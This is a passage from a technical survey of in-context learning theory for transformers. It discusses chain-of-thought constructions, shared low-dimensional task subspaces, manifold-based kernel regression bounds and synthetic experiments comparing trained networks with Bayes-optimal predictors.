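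The theorem also uses a one-layer transformer whose width grows like the vocabulary size to the power $n+1$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and documents of $n = 100$ tokens, that is more than $10^{470}$. A network of that size can memorise the probability of every possible text, so the result does not explain how a model of realistic size learns the subtasks.

The latent-task account is still closer to ordinary language in one important respect, because its steps do different things, while every step in the Gaussian and regression proofs repeats the same operation. Huang and colleagues leave open whether chain of thought can also give transformers compositional reasoning, in which a model combines different kinds of steps.

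### Written reasoning and vector estimates

A thought token in these constructions is a vector of real numbers that the network passes back to itself unchanged. A language model must instead output a token from a fixed vocabulary at each step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while a single estimate of $w$ in 10 dimensions takes up 320 bits at 32-bit precision. A model could write the ten numbers out in digits, but it would need many tokens per step and would lose precision to rounding.

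Gradient descent and EM tolerate some rounding because each step rereads all the data and corrects the previous estimate. Much written reasoning has no such correction. If a model writes that 4 boxes of 5 chocolates hold 25 and then correctly subtracts 2, it gets 23, and a later step would have to return to the question to notice the mistake. The proof that errors do not accumulate in Huang and colleagues' network therefore does not apply to such reasoning.

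Teacher forcing is also easier to define for vectors, because the theorists choose the algorithm, step size and number of steps, and can compute the one correct next estimate for any prompt. A language model instead learns from text by many writers, who skip steps, take different routes to the same answer and sometimes make mistakes.

Also, in Huang and colleagues' network, earlier computation can affect the answer only through the chain, because the layer computes each new estimate from the demonstrations and the last thought token. A language model has dozens of layers, and attention lets each new token use the activations at all earlier tokens. Some of the computation behind an answer can therefore happen in those activations without appearing in the written steps.

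## Proofs for tasks that share a low-dimensional subspace

In the regression proofs so far, a task's weight vector $w$ can point in any direction, so the prompt has to supply all $d$ of its entries. If the weight vectors of all tasks lie in a shared $r$-dimensional subspace that the model learned in training, the prompt only has to supply $r$ numbers.

### The model and a count

In the model of Tang and colleagues, $w = U\beta$, where the shared $d \times r$ matrix $U$ has orthonormal columns and the $r$ entries of $\beta$ are Gaussian. Labels are noiseless, so

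$$y_i = w^\top x_i = \beta^\top z_i, \qquad z_i = U^\top x_i.$$

The label depends on the input only through the $r$ numbers in $z_i$, which Tang and colleagues call the input's concept coordinates. The other $d-r$ coordinates, $t_i$, do not affect the label. In the film reviewer example, if reviewers have a third preference besides pace and humour, then $d=100$ and $r=3$.

Each demonstration gives one linear equation. Someone who knows $U$ has three unknowns, so three independent demonstrations determine $\beta$ and therefore the label of every possible query. With only the prompt and no knowledge of $U$, they would need 100. Choosing the shortest $w$ that fits just three demonstrations leaves, on average, 97% of the squared error when the inputs have identity covariance.

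The advantage remains when the labels are noisy. With 500 demonstrations and Gaussian inputs, ordinary least squares on all 100 coordinates adds an expected squared error of 25% of the noise variance, compared with 0.6% for least squares on the three relevant coordinates.

### Ridge regression in two parts

Tang and colleagues do not analyse a transformer. They use ridge regression as a stand-in, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared length of the weights. Their version works with all $d$ coordinates and has no access to $U$. They prove that its prediction nevertheless splits exactly into two parts for every prompt and query:

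$$f(x) = z^\top\hat\beta + \Delta(x).$$

The vector $\hat\beta$ is what ridge regression would estimate if given only the concept coordinates. The remainder $\Delta$ is the leakage, which arises because ridge regression also puts some weight on the nuisance coordinates.

An example shows where the leakage comes from. Suppose a reviewer rates films by pace alone, and the only demonstration is a film with pace 1, humour 1 and rating 1. Regression on pace gives the correct rule, that the rating equals the pace. Ridge regression on both coordinates, with a tiny penalty, gives each a weight of one half, because either one explains the rating equally well. For a film with pace 1 and humour $-1$, the first part of the prediction is 1 and the leakage is $-1$, so the prediction is 0.

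This happens whenever pace and humour are correlated in the prompt, even if they are unrelated in general. The leakage is proportional to the sample covariance between the two kinds of coordinates, which is rarely zero in a finite prompt.

To bound the leakage, Tang and colleagues assume that the covariance $\Lambda$ is block-diagonal, meaning that $U^\top\Lambda U_\perp=0$, where the columns of $U_\perp$ span the nuisance directions. Since the inputs are Gaussian, the concept and nuisance coordinates are then independent. For films, knowing the pace and the humour would not help you predict the budget or the age of the lead actor. The assumption also means that the shared subspace must be spanned by principal axes of the inputs, although nothing about the tasks requires this.

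The analysis also covers a near-block-diagonal case, where the cross-covariance has size at most $\rho$. The bound then gains a term proportional to $\rho$ that does not shrink as the prompt gets longer. This term comes from the proof technique, not from a limit on what the prompt reveals, since ridge regression with a vanishing penalty recovers $w$ from enough noiseless demonstrations whenever $\Lambda$ is invertible.

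### Does the error depend on $r$?

The headline claim is that the leading error terms scale with $r$. With a penalty of order $1/M$, and leaving out logarithms and constants, the bound for the block-diagonal case is

$$\|z\|\,\frac{\sqrt r}{M} \;+\; \Big(\|t\| + \sqrt{\tfrac{v}{M}}\,\|z\|\Big)\sqrt{\frac{v\,r}{M}},$$

where $v$ is the total variance of the nuisance coordinates. The first term is the error in estimating $\beta$, and it does depend only on $r$ and $M$. The second term bounds the leakage, and it contains $v$ and $\|t\|$.

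For identity covariance, $v=d-r$ and $\|t\|$ is about $\sqrt{d-r}$, so the leakage bound is roughly $(d-r)\sqrt{r/M}$. The table sets all constants to one and uses $d=100$ and $r=3$, so a typical label has size 1.7. The last column gives ridge regression's typical error, calculated from standard formulas for random matrices.

| Demonstrations | Error in $\beta$ (bound) | Leakage (bound) | Typical total error |
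|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 30 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 5.6 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 1.7 | 0.0002 |

The leakage bound dominates in every row, and it falls to the size of a typical label only after about 10,000 demonstrations. Most of the bound is slack, because the proof allows for directions that the demonstrations do not cover, and no such directions remain when there are many more than 100 demonstrations.

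With 50 demonstrations, however, the dependence on $d$ is real. The prompt covers only half of the 100 directions, so ridge regression loses on average at least half of the squared length of $w$. This share is the same for $r=3$ and $r=100$, because with identity covariance ridge regression treats all directions alike.

Tang and colleagues partly concede this, noting that ridge regression on all coordinates remains sensitive to the nuisance directions unless something limits their scale. They mention whitening as one remedy, which rescales the inputs so that every direction has variance 1, but that produces the identity covariance used in the table. A small total variance does help. If the 97 nuisance coordinates had a total variance of 1, the leakage bound at 50 demonstrations would drop from 30 to 0.3.

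A small $r$ can therefore help only when $U$ is known. Tang and colleagues show that the Bayes-optimal predictor, which uses $U$, is ridge regression on the concept coordinates, and that changing the query's nuisance coordinates does not affect its output. Their prediction about activations, which they test by patching Llama-3-8B, also assumes that the network has learned the subspace.

### Finding the subspace

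In principle, $r$ tasks are enough to recover the column space of $U$. For one task, the average of $yx$ over unlimited demonstrations is $\Lambda U\beta$, and multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ gives $U\beta$, a vector in the subspace. The vectors from $r$ tasks span the subspace almost surely. Tang and colleagues note that the demonstrations have to be grouped by task, because the average over all tasks is zero. Their result assumes a known $\Lambda$ and exact averages, and it does not establish whether training a network finds the subspace.

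Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, study that for a one-layer linear transformer. The prediction is again $x_{\text{query}}^\top W$ times the average of $y_ix_i$, and the inputs have a covariance proportional to the identity. After training on long prompts, the main part of the prediction is

$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top\,UU^\top\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_ix_i\Big),$$

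in units where the covariance is the identity. The matrix $UU^\top$ projects onto the shared subspace, so it removes everything in the estimate that could not belong to a task of the family. This is the leakage that ridge regression cannot avoid.

Training on noisy averages helps the network learn this projection. If training prompts were infinitely long, the average would equal $w$, which always lies in the subspace. The loss would then determine only what $W$ does to vectors in the subspace and leave the rest of $W$ at its random starting values. In a finite prompt, the average has random errors in all $d$ directions, so any weight $W$ gives to directions outside the subspace adds noise to the prediction, and training pushes that weight towards zero.

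Takanami and colleagues confirmed this with 40-dimensional inputs and 60 distinct tasks. Networks trained on exact averages did not improve on new tasks as the subspace got smaller, while networks trained on finite prompts did better the longer those prompts were.

With $d=100$, $r=3$, and 50 demonstrations per prompt in training and at test, the one-layer network of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, trained on tasks that can point in any direction, leaves 67% of the squared error. Projection reduces the problem to three dimensions, and the same calculation then gives 7%.

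One layer still can't solve equations, though. With three demonstrations, which determine the task exactly, it leaves 57%.

### Too few distinct tasks

Takanami and colleagues also count how many distinct tasks training needs. They let $d$, $r$, $M$ and the number $B$ of distinct tasks grow in proportion, and draw $T$ training prompts from those tasks, so tasks repeat. For long training prompts and noiseless labels, the squared error on a new task from the same subspace, as a share of the label variance, is

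$$\frac rM\left(1+\frac{1-r/d}{T/d^2-1}\right) \qquad\text{if } B>r \text{ and } T>d^2.$$

With very many training prompts this is simply $r/M$, so here the error of a trained network does depend on the small dimension alone.

If $B<r$, the training tasks do not span the whole subspace, and a fraction $1-B/r$ of a new task's squared length lies in directions that training never used. With $r=100$ and $B=50$, about half of the error remains however long the test prompt is. The change at $B=r$ is sharp in the limit and gradual for finite training prompts. In a small softmax network, Takanami and colleagues found that a small $r$ helped, but they saw no sharp change.

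With $d=1{,}000$ and $r=100$, a little more than 100 distinct tasks suffice, but the formula requires over a million prompts, one for each entry of $W$. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that includes a non-rigorous step, but simulations agree closely with the formula.

A new task with no relation to the subspace fares badly. If $w$ points in a random direction, the projection keeps only a share $r/d$ of it, and with many training prompts the error is

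$$1-\frac rd+\frac rM.$$

For $d=100$ and $r=3$, at least 97% of the error remains. A smaller $r$ therefore lowers the error on tasks inside the family and raises it on tasks outside.

Noisy training labels further increase the error on tasks outside the subspace. They leave random entries in the part of $W$ that should be zero, which these tasks activate. Takanami and colleagues find that the noise in these entries grows with the square root of the length of the training prompts, because longer prompts push the entries towards zero less strongly.

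### Tasks at an angle to the subspace

A new task may also lie partly inside the subspace. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, measure this with an angle. They train on tasks from one $r$-dimensional subspace and test on tasks from another, tilted by an angle $\theta$ in each of its $r$ directions. For identity covariance and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the best one-layer linear transformer tends to

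$$r\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2$$

as both training and test prompts become infinitely long.

This follows because the network predicts with $UU^\top w$ instead of $w$, and the part of $w$ that the projection removes has expected squared length $r\sin^2\theta$. The label variance apart from noise is $r$, so a tilt of 30 degrees leaves a quarter of it unexplained, 45 degrees half, and 90 degrees all of it.

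The missing part of the task can be recovered from the prompt. Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2 model on such tasks in 20 dimensions and found the same error as in the formula, although each prompt contained 150 noiseless demonstrations and ordinary least squares needs only 20 to find $w$ exactly. The deeper softmax network evidently relied on the subspace it had been trained on, even when the demonstrations were inconsistent with it.

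### Several training subspaces

The outcome changes if training draws tasks from several subspaces. Suppose half of the training tasks lie in one $r$-dimensional subspace and half in another orthogonal to it. Kwon and colleagues prove that the best linear network handles tasks from any subspace between the two, including mixtures that have probability zero in training. For example, if every reviewer in training cares only about pace or only about humour, the network can also make predictions for a reviewer who cares about both.

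A single matrix $W$ can only project onto the span of both subspaces, which contains all the mixtures, and cannot represent one subspace or the other. The generalisation comes from this limitation, but it also has a drawback.

Let $r_{\text{span}}$ be the dimension of the span. With noiseless labels, the error falls below $\delta$ once the training prompts, and the equally long or longer test prompts, have more than

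$$(r_{\text{span}}+1)\Big(\frac r\delta-1\Big)$$

demonstrations. The input dimension $d$ does not appear. For $r=3$, bringing the error down to 10% of the label variance takes 36 demonstrations if all training tasks share one subspace, 63 if there are two subspaces and 279 if there are ten. The new task is no harder in the last case. A predictor that knew the ten subspaces could find the right one and solve the task with four noiseless demonstrations, because four equations in three unknowns almost never have a solution in a wrong subspace.

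Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning sometimes seems to succeed on tasks unlike those in training because the new tasks lie in the span of the old ones. That fits their GPT-2 model, which also generalised to the mixtures when they trained it on two subspaces. Nobody can list the training subspaces of a language model, so it is hard to say which tasks would count against the explanation.

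### Overlapping subspaces and the speed of training

Training on several families of tasks can also be faster. Networks that learn in context often go through a plateau, where the loss barely falls for a long time and then drops suddenly. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, explain why related families shorten this plateau. They compare training on two $r$-dimensional families that share some directions with training on a single family that varies equally in all directions of the two families' combined span.

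The proof assumes gradient flow and infinitely long prompts. In each direction $i$, the network's effective weight is a product $v\lambda_i^2$, where $v$ is common to all directions, and training must raise this product from almost zero to one. Products of small numbers grow slowly at first, which causes the plateau. A direction that both families share has twice the task variance of one that belongs to a single family, so its $\lambda_i$ grows faster and pulls $v$ up. Once the network has learned the shared directions, $v$ is large, so it learns the remaining directions quickly.

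If $\kappa$ is the fraction of directions in the span that both families share, the length of the plateau relative to the single family is about

$$\frac{1+\kappa}{1+\sqrt\kappa}.$$

The plateau shortens most when about 17% of the directions are shared, and even then it is only 17% shorter. With no overlap, it is no shorter. The derivation assumes small starting weights and an approximate relation between the growth rates of the two kinds of direction. This relation matches simulations.

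This result does not require two families, because in the limit of long prompts the training dynamics depend on the tasks only through the covariance of $w$. One Gaussian family with the same unequal variances would train just as fast.

The small starting weights also explain why this network can learn the projection from exact averages, while the networks of Takanami and colleagues could not. The weights on directions outside the span never change during training, but they start near zero and so add little error. After training, the error on tasks tilted out of the combined span by an angle $\theta$ is $r_{\text{span}}\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2$. This is the single-subspace formula, with $r_{\text{span}}$ now the number of directions in which the test tasks vary.

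### Tasks that are not linear

The same division of labour appears in theories of nonlinear tasks. In a single-index task, the label is a nonlinear function of one inner product $w^\top x$. *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024) studies polynomial single-index tasks whose directions $w$ all lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace. It finds that the prompt length a pretrained transformer needs is almost independent of the input dimension $d$. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves error bounds for low-rank linear tasks and for multi-index tasks, where the label depends on several inner products.

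Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, define the dimension of a task family without assuming a shared subspace. They call a family $r$-dimensional if about $\epsilon^{-r}$ representative tasks are enough for every task to lie within distance $\epsilon$ of one of them. A family with two adjustable parameters typically needs about 100 representatives for $\epsilon=0.1$.

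The transformer has three layers and softmax attention, and it stores the values of these representatives in its parameters. It compares the labels in the prompt with the values each representative would have given, and uses a softmax to give more weight to the representatives that agree better. Its prediction is the weighted average of the representatives' values at the query.

For tasks that do not change too abruptly with the input (Lipschitz functions), and noiseless labels, the expected squared error of the best-fitting network of this design is at most of order

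$$N^{-1/3}+\left(\frac{N^2}{B}\right)^{2/(r+3r_x+2)}$$

up to logarithms. Here $r_x$ is the dimension of the inputs, and each of the $B$ training prompts has its own task. The first term contains no dimension at all, so once training has covered the family, the prompt length needed no longer depends on how complicated the tasks or inputs are.

The second term makes the data requirement large. With $r=2$ and $r_x=5$, bringing both terms to 0.1 takes about $3\times10^{15}$ training prompts of 1,000 demonstrations each, even with all constants set to one. The theorem also concerns the network with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent may not reach.

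A transformer did much better in their experiment than one would expect from such numbers. They used quadratic polynomials in five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one network on all such polynomials and another on those whose coefficient vectors lie in a hidden two-dimensional subspace. This is the shared-subspace model with $d=21$ and $r=2$, applied to polynomial terms instead of raw inputs. The table gives the mean squared error on new tasks from the hidden subspace.

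| Demonstrations | Trained on the subspace | Trained on all quadratics | Ridge regression on 21 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.017 | 0.355 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.038 |

With four demonstrations, the network that had learned the subspace had about a ninth of the error of the other two methods. It did not learn the subspace perfectly, since it still made errors after 20 demonstrations and two are enough to determine a noiseless task in this family. Its error hardly fell between 16 and 20 demonstrations, while ridge regression's error dropped by three quarters and would reach almost zero soon after 21.

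Shi and colleagues' guarantee covers only tasks in the family, and their construction seems more limited than the projection. A projection works for every task in the span, however large the task's weights. The construction's softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so its prediction always lies between the values of the stored representatives. If no reviewer in training gave pace a weight above 1, the construction would underestimate one who gives it a weight of 5, even though that reviewer judges by the same features.

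## Proofs for inputs that lie on a low-dimensional manifold

A shared subspace makes prediction easier by restricting the tasks, but the tasks can be almost arbitrary if the inputs lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Suppose we have twelve photographs of the cup on its turntable, taken 30 degrees apart. Every other view is then within 15 degrees of one of them. If the label changes gradually as the cup turns, a model can predict the label of a new view from the nearest photographs, whatever rule produced the labels.

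According to the manifold hypothesis, much high-dimensional data lies on or near a low-dimensional surface. Theorists had proved that ordinary neural networks learn faster on such data, but comparable theory for transformers was still limited when *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) appeared.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues express gradual change as Hölder smoothness. A function $f$ on the manifold is Hölder with exponent $a$, between 0 and 1, if for some constant $L$

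$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\cdot \mathrm{dist}(x,x')^a .$$

When $a=1$, halving the distance between two inputs halves the largest possible difference between their labels, whereas when $a=\frac12$ the distance must fall to a quarter to have the same effect. Distance is measured along the manifold because a curve can bend back towards itself, so points far apart along it can be close in the surrounding space. For example, two photographs of a cup with a nearly symmetric pattern can have similar pixels even though the cup was turned halfway round between them.

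### Attention as a weighted average of labels

Kernel regression, a method from the 1960s, suits such functions. It predicts a weighted average of the labels, with weights that fall with distance from the query:

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^N \alpha_i\,y_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(-\frac{\|x_{\text{query}}-x_i\|^2}{h^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose three demonstrations lie at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 from the query and have labels 10, 20 and 60. With $h=1$ their weights are 67%, 32% and 2%, and the prediction is 13.9. With $h=0.5$ the nearest demonstration gets 95% of the weight and the prediction is 10.5.

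Softmax attention already has this form, so it only needs the right scores. The squared distance expands to $\|x_{\text{query}}\|^2-2x_{\text{query}}^\top x_i+\|x_i\|^2$. The first term is the same for every demonstration and cancels in the softmax, and the second is an inner product, which attention already computes. The third must be handled separately unless all inputs have the same norm, in which case it also cancels.

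Shen and colleagues solve this with a five-layer network and a prompt that ends with $N$ blank tokens. The first four layers use ReLU attention to write three things into blank token $i$: the difference between the query and $x_i$, the squared length of that difference, and the label $y_i$. A final softmax layer computes the weighted average from these tokens. The computation is exact for every function and every set of inputs.

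The weights store the bandwidth $h$ but nothing about the task. They don't have to store the shape of the manifold either, because within a small neighbourhood, distances through the surrounding space are almost the same as distances along the manifold, and kernel regression adapts to it automatically. A network with a shared task subspace, by contrast, has to learn the subspace in training. The stored bandwidth does set a fixed length scale. If all inputs become three times larger at test time, the network behaves as if $h$ were a third of its value, and on a two-dimensional surface it averages over about a ninth as many demonstrations.

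This construction is a poor guide to what training produces. For 10,000 demonstrations in 10 dimensions, it uses up to 100,000 attention heads in a layer and allows weights of up to about $10^{24}$, ignoring constants.

### Attention scores in a trained network

To see whether training leads to something similar, Shen and colleagues trained five-layer networks with one head per layer on functions defined on a sphere. They then compared the last layer's attention scores with the Gaussian weights $e^{-\|x_{\text{query}}-x_i\|^2}$ for 5,000 new prompts. The average correlation was 0.86 with 4 demonstrations, 0.75 with 8, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32.

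The scores therefore tend to fall with distance, but the evidence for kernel regression is modest. Four points often correlate strongly by chance, and the average p-value at that length was 0.14. A correlation of 0.67 means the Gaussian weights account for about 45% of the variation in the scores. The sphere is also the most favourable manifold for this test, because all its points have the same norm, so a softmax over plain inner products already gives Gaussian kernel weights.

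The theory also allows more complex tasks than the ones tested. Each function was a weighted sum of the same ten functions, so at most ten numbers define a task, and a network could learn to solve for them as in the shared-subspace model. That would outperform kernel regression and might explain why the correlation falls as prompts get longer.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the attention scores of one GPT-2 head for five sentences and saw a kernel-like shape when they plotted them. But any list of positive numbers decreases when sorted from highest to lowest, so these curves don't show how attention varies with distance.

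### The error bound

The main theorem concerns the network with the lowest training loss on $B$ tasks, each with $N$ exactly labelled demonstrations drawn uniformly from an $r$-dimensional manifold. The test prompt also has $N$ demonstrations, so $M=N$. The expected squared error on a new task is at most

$$C_1\,N d^3\sqrt{\frac{\log(NdB)}{B}} \;+\; C_2\,N^{-\frac{2a}{2a+r}}(\log N)^{1+\frac{3r}{2}} .$$

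The first term is the error from learning a procedure from a limited number of tasks, and it falls like $B^{-1/2}$. The second is the error of kernel regression. Within a distance $h$ of the query, labels differ from the correct one by at most about $h^a$, which contributes $h^{2a}$ to the squared error. A patch of radius $h$ on an $r$-dimensional surface contains about $Nh^r$ demonstrations, and averaging over them leaves an error of about $1/(Nh^r)$. These two errors are equal when $h=N^{-1/(2a+r)}$, and each is then $N^{-2a/(2a+r)}$.

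This error is polynomial in $N$, although the abstract describes it as scaling exponentially with the prompt length. With $a=1$, halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations when $r=2$ and $2^{51}$ times as many when $r=100$.

The table gives the parts of the second term for $N=10{,}000$ and $a=1$, with all constants set to one.

| Intrinsic dimension $r$ | Bandwidth $h$ | Demonstrations within $h$ | $N^{-2/(2+r)}$ | Logarithmic factor |
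|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.01 | 7,200 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 0.22 | $3\times10^{15}$ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.2 | 0.83 | $4\times10^{145}$ |

The fourth column shows that 10,000 demonstrations provide about a hundred useful neighbours when the intrinsic dimension is 2, but only about one when it is 100.

The values in the last column make the bound uninformative at this size. For $r=2$ the product is 72, but a model that always predicts 0 has a squared error of at most 1 when the labels lie between $-1$ and 1. The product grows with $N$ until about 3,000 demonstrations and drops below 1 only at about 200 billion. The logarithms come from the proof, since kernel regression does not need them.

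Shen and colleagues call the rate near-optimal because it matches a known lower limit, but that limit is for noisy labels, and their labels are exact. With exact labels, copying the label of the nearest demonstration gives a squared error of order $N^{-2a/r}$, which in the first row is 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

### The number of training tasks

For the second term to dominate, the theorem needs roughly

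$$B \gtrsim N^{\frac{4a}{2a+r}}\,N^2\,d^6\log(Nd).$$

With $N=100$, $d=10$, $a=1$ and $r=2$, the formula gives about $7\times10^{12}$ tasks. The intrinsic dimension controls the exponent of $N$, but the full dimension remains as a factor. For vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama-3-8B, the formula gives about $6\times10^{28}$ tasks.

Much of this comes from the size of the constructed network. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network with only about $\log N$ weights, because the network runs gradient descent on a local polynomial fit and every token shares the same weights. It needs on the order of $N^{2a/(2a+d)}\log^3 N$ tasks. For $N=100$, $a=1$ and inputs that fill two dimensions, this expression is about 980, compared with 340 million from the formula above.

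Local polynomials also reduce the error for functions with $a>1$, whose slopes change gradually as well as their values. With $a=3$ and two dimensions, the error at $N=10{,}000$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001. But Ching and colleagues don't assume that the inputs lie on a manifold, so their rate depends on the full dimension. They list low-dimensional structure as future work.

Fitting polynomials can also bring back the assumption of known covariance. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), early attention layers compute features of each input, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. A final linear-attention layer then does regression on these features, using a stored matrix that approximates the inverse of their covariance. If the distribution of the inputs changes at test time, the stored matrix is wrong, as in the linear proofs.

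### Noise and several manifolds

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, add noise to both the inputs and the labels, and let the inputs lie on several separate manifolds with their own dimensions and smoothness. If manifold $k$ has dimension $r_k$, smoothness $a_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the inputs, the best guaranteed error is of order

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,(N\pi_k)^{-\frac{2a_k}{2a_k+r_k}} .$$

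Suppose 90% of the inputs lie on a curve and 10% on an eight-dimensional piece, with $a_k=1$ and $N=10{,}000$. The sum is then 0.027, and the eight-dimensional piece accounts for 92% of it. A single average dimension for a dataset can therefore be misleading.

Seo and Kim prove that no predictor can beat this rate on every distribution of tasks, however many tasks it has trained on, because the prompt is the only source of information about the new function. They also prove that a transformer can achieve the rate. It first uses the inputs in the prompt to estimate the plane tangent to the manifold near the query, and then fits a polynomial in that plane.

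The construction is enormous, however, because it finds the plane by searching a grid whose size is a power of $N$. For a surface in 64 dimensions with $a\le1$, the exponent is 188. The weights also store each manifold's dimension, smoothness and share of the inputs, so only the plane and the function come from the prompt.

### What low-dimensional inputs leave unchanged

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, separate the training and test prompt lengths. Their bound on the excess error, measured against the best network of the same type, has the form

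$$B^{-1/s}+N^{-1/(d+1)}+M^{-1/(d+1)}+\frac1N$$

for a single numerical label, up to constants. The number $s$ measures how varied the tasks are. If all input-label pairs lie on one $r$-dimensional manifold with $r>2$, then $r$ replaces $d+1$ in the two middle terms. The term for the number of tasks stays the same.

With $d=100$ and $M=1{,}000$, the third term is 0.93 in general and 0.1 if the pairs lie on a three-dimensional manifold. With $s=20$, a million training tasks give a first term of 0.5 with or without the manifold, and halving that term would take a million times as many tasks. Low-dimensional data might also make the tasks less varied, which would lower $s$, but the theorem doesn't assume this.

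Input-label pairs usually have one more dimension than the inputs. If the inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface and the same input can have different labels in different tasks, the pairs fill three dimensions.

The same separation appears for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. In *Transformer-based In-Context Score Operator Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), the prompt consists of $N$ samples from a new distribution, and the error due to the limited prompt size falls as $N^{-2/(r+6)}$. Generalising to new distributions still requires many diverse training tasks.

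### The bounds and trained networks

Shen and colleagues compared their bound with networks trained on 400 to 6,400 tasks. At a fixed prompt length, the error fell at first like $B^{-1/2}$ and then more slowly, which is consistent with the formula. With more tasks, the error also fell faster as prompts got longer. But the first term of the bound increases with $N$, while the measured error fell with $N$ even at 400 tasks. For their largest experiment, with 256 demonstrations and 6,400 tasks, the first term is about 340 with $C_1=1$, so the bound gives no usable estimate of the actual error.

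Seo and Kim ran a larger test, with 40,000 demonstrations per prompt in 64 dimensions, on twelve manifolds of dimension 2 to 8. They compared a transformer with 286,401 weights to a local polynomial method that was given the dimension, the smoothness and the true plane at each query. The polynomial method had a mean squared error of 0.00069.

| Training tasks | Transformer's error | Relative to the polynomial method |
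|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0145 | 21 |
| 200,000 | 0.00092 | 1.33 |
| 500,000 | 0.00054 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00051 | 0.73 |

Networks with more tasks also trained for longer, and each row is a single training run. Still, a network with no built-in geometry overtook a method that had the correct geometry. This doesn't contradict the lower limit, which is for the hardest distribution of tasks. These functions all came from one random procedure, so the network could probably learn what typical functions look like. Seo and Kim give the extreme case, in which every task is the zero function and a network that always outputs zero makes no error. Their formula also gives only the rate, not the constant factor. With the constant set to one, it gives 0.07 for this experiment, over a hundred times the transformer's error.

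Even a reliable measurement of $r$ would therefore not predict a language model's error. The error could fall faster than $N^{-2a/(2a+r)}$ because the tasks are easier than the hardest ones. It could fall more slowly because the theorems assume a nearly minimal training loss on tasks of the same kind, and a language model was never trained on that problem. For equally smooth tasks, extra demonstrations should reduce the error faster when the inputs have a lower intrinsic dimension, and this is easier to test than the exact rate.

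## Experiments on small transformers trained on synthetic tasks

Many of the bounds in these proofs are too loose to predict a network's error, so researchers also train small networks on synthetic tasks and measure the error directly. Because they generate the tasks, they know the true distribution and can compute the Bayes-optimal prediction for a prompt, at least approximately. They can also break one assumption while keeping the others.

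For squared error, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the total error exactly into the gap between the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor, and the uncertainty that remains because the prompt doesn't fully determine the task. If a network has an error of 0.30 and the Bayes-optimal predictor has 0.28, better training could reduce the error by at most 0.02. This subtraction isn't possible for natural language, because the true posterior is unknown. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that, for the same reason, earlier work could not tell Bayesian computation from learned heuristics.

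### A match with the posterior mean

An early comparison of this kind used a Gaussian mixture over tasks instead of inputs. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless linear regression in 10 dimensions. Each task's weight vector came from one of two Gaussian components with equal probability. Its first entry was 3 in one component and $-3$ in the other, and the remaining nine entries were standard Gaussian in both.

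The Bayes-optimal prediction is the posterior mean, which is the average of every task's prediction, weighted by the task's probability given the prompt. Suppose the first demonstration has an input with first entry 1 and other entries whose squares sum to 9. Its label is $3$ for the first cloud or $-3$ for the second, plus noise of variance 9. If the label is 3, the odds in favour of the first cloud are $e^2\approx7.4$ to 1, a probability of 88%. The best estimate of the first weight is $0.88\times3-0.12\times3\approx2.3$, and it moves towards 3 or $-3$ with more demonstrations.

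The transformer's error almost exactly matched that of the posterior mean at every prompt length, and both reached zero after 10 demonstrations. Because different predictions can have the same average error, Panwar and colleagues also solved for the weight vector implied by the network's predictions on 20 inputs per prompt, and it was almost identical to the Bayesian one.

They conclude that transformers need not recognise the task before solving it, since the posterior mean does both at once. But a network that first computed the 88% and then combined two separate solutions would give the same outputs, so the experiment can't rule out a separate recognition step.

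Larger mixtures probably behave similarly. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that uncertainty about which family a task belongs to shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, so after a few demonstrations nearly all the remaining error comes from uncertainty about the task within its family.

### Training on several covariances

The known-covariance theorem concerns one linear layer, and Shen, Zhou and colleagues also tested a larger network. They compared their one-layer linear model with a three-layer softmax transformer on Gaussian mixtures in 20 dimensions, measuring error as the largest gap between a network's class probabilities and the true ones. In both networks, the error fell as training and test prompts got longer and rose with the number of classes, as the theorem predicts. The one-layer model's error fell almost to zero when both prompt lengths reached 2,000.

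They then changed the training data in two ways, always with three classes and 100 demonstrations per training prompt:

- **Unequal means.** For each task they drew a whole number from 0 to 9 and centred the class means around the point with that number in every coordinate. At 9, the classes lie about 40 from the origin but only about 6 from each other, so the missing intercept matters a great deal.
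- **Several covariances.** They mixed prompts with the original covariance and prompts with three others.

Both changes hurt both networks, but they hurt the three-layer one less.

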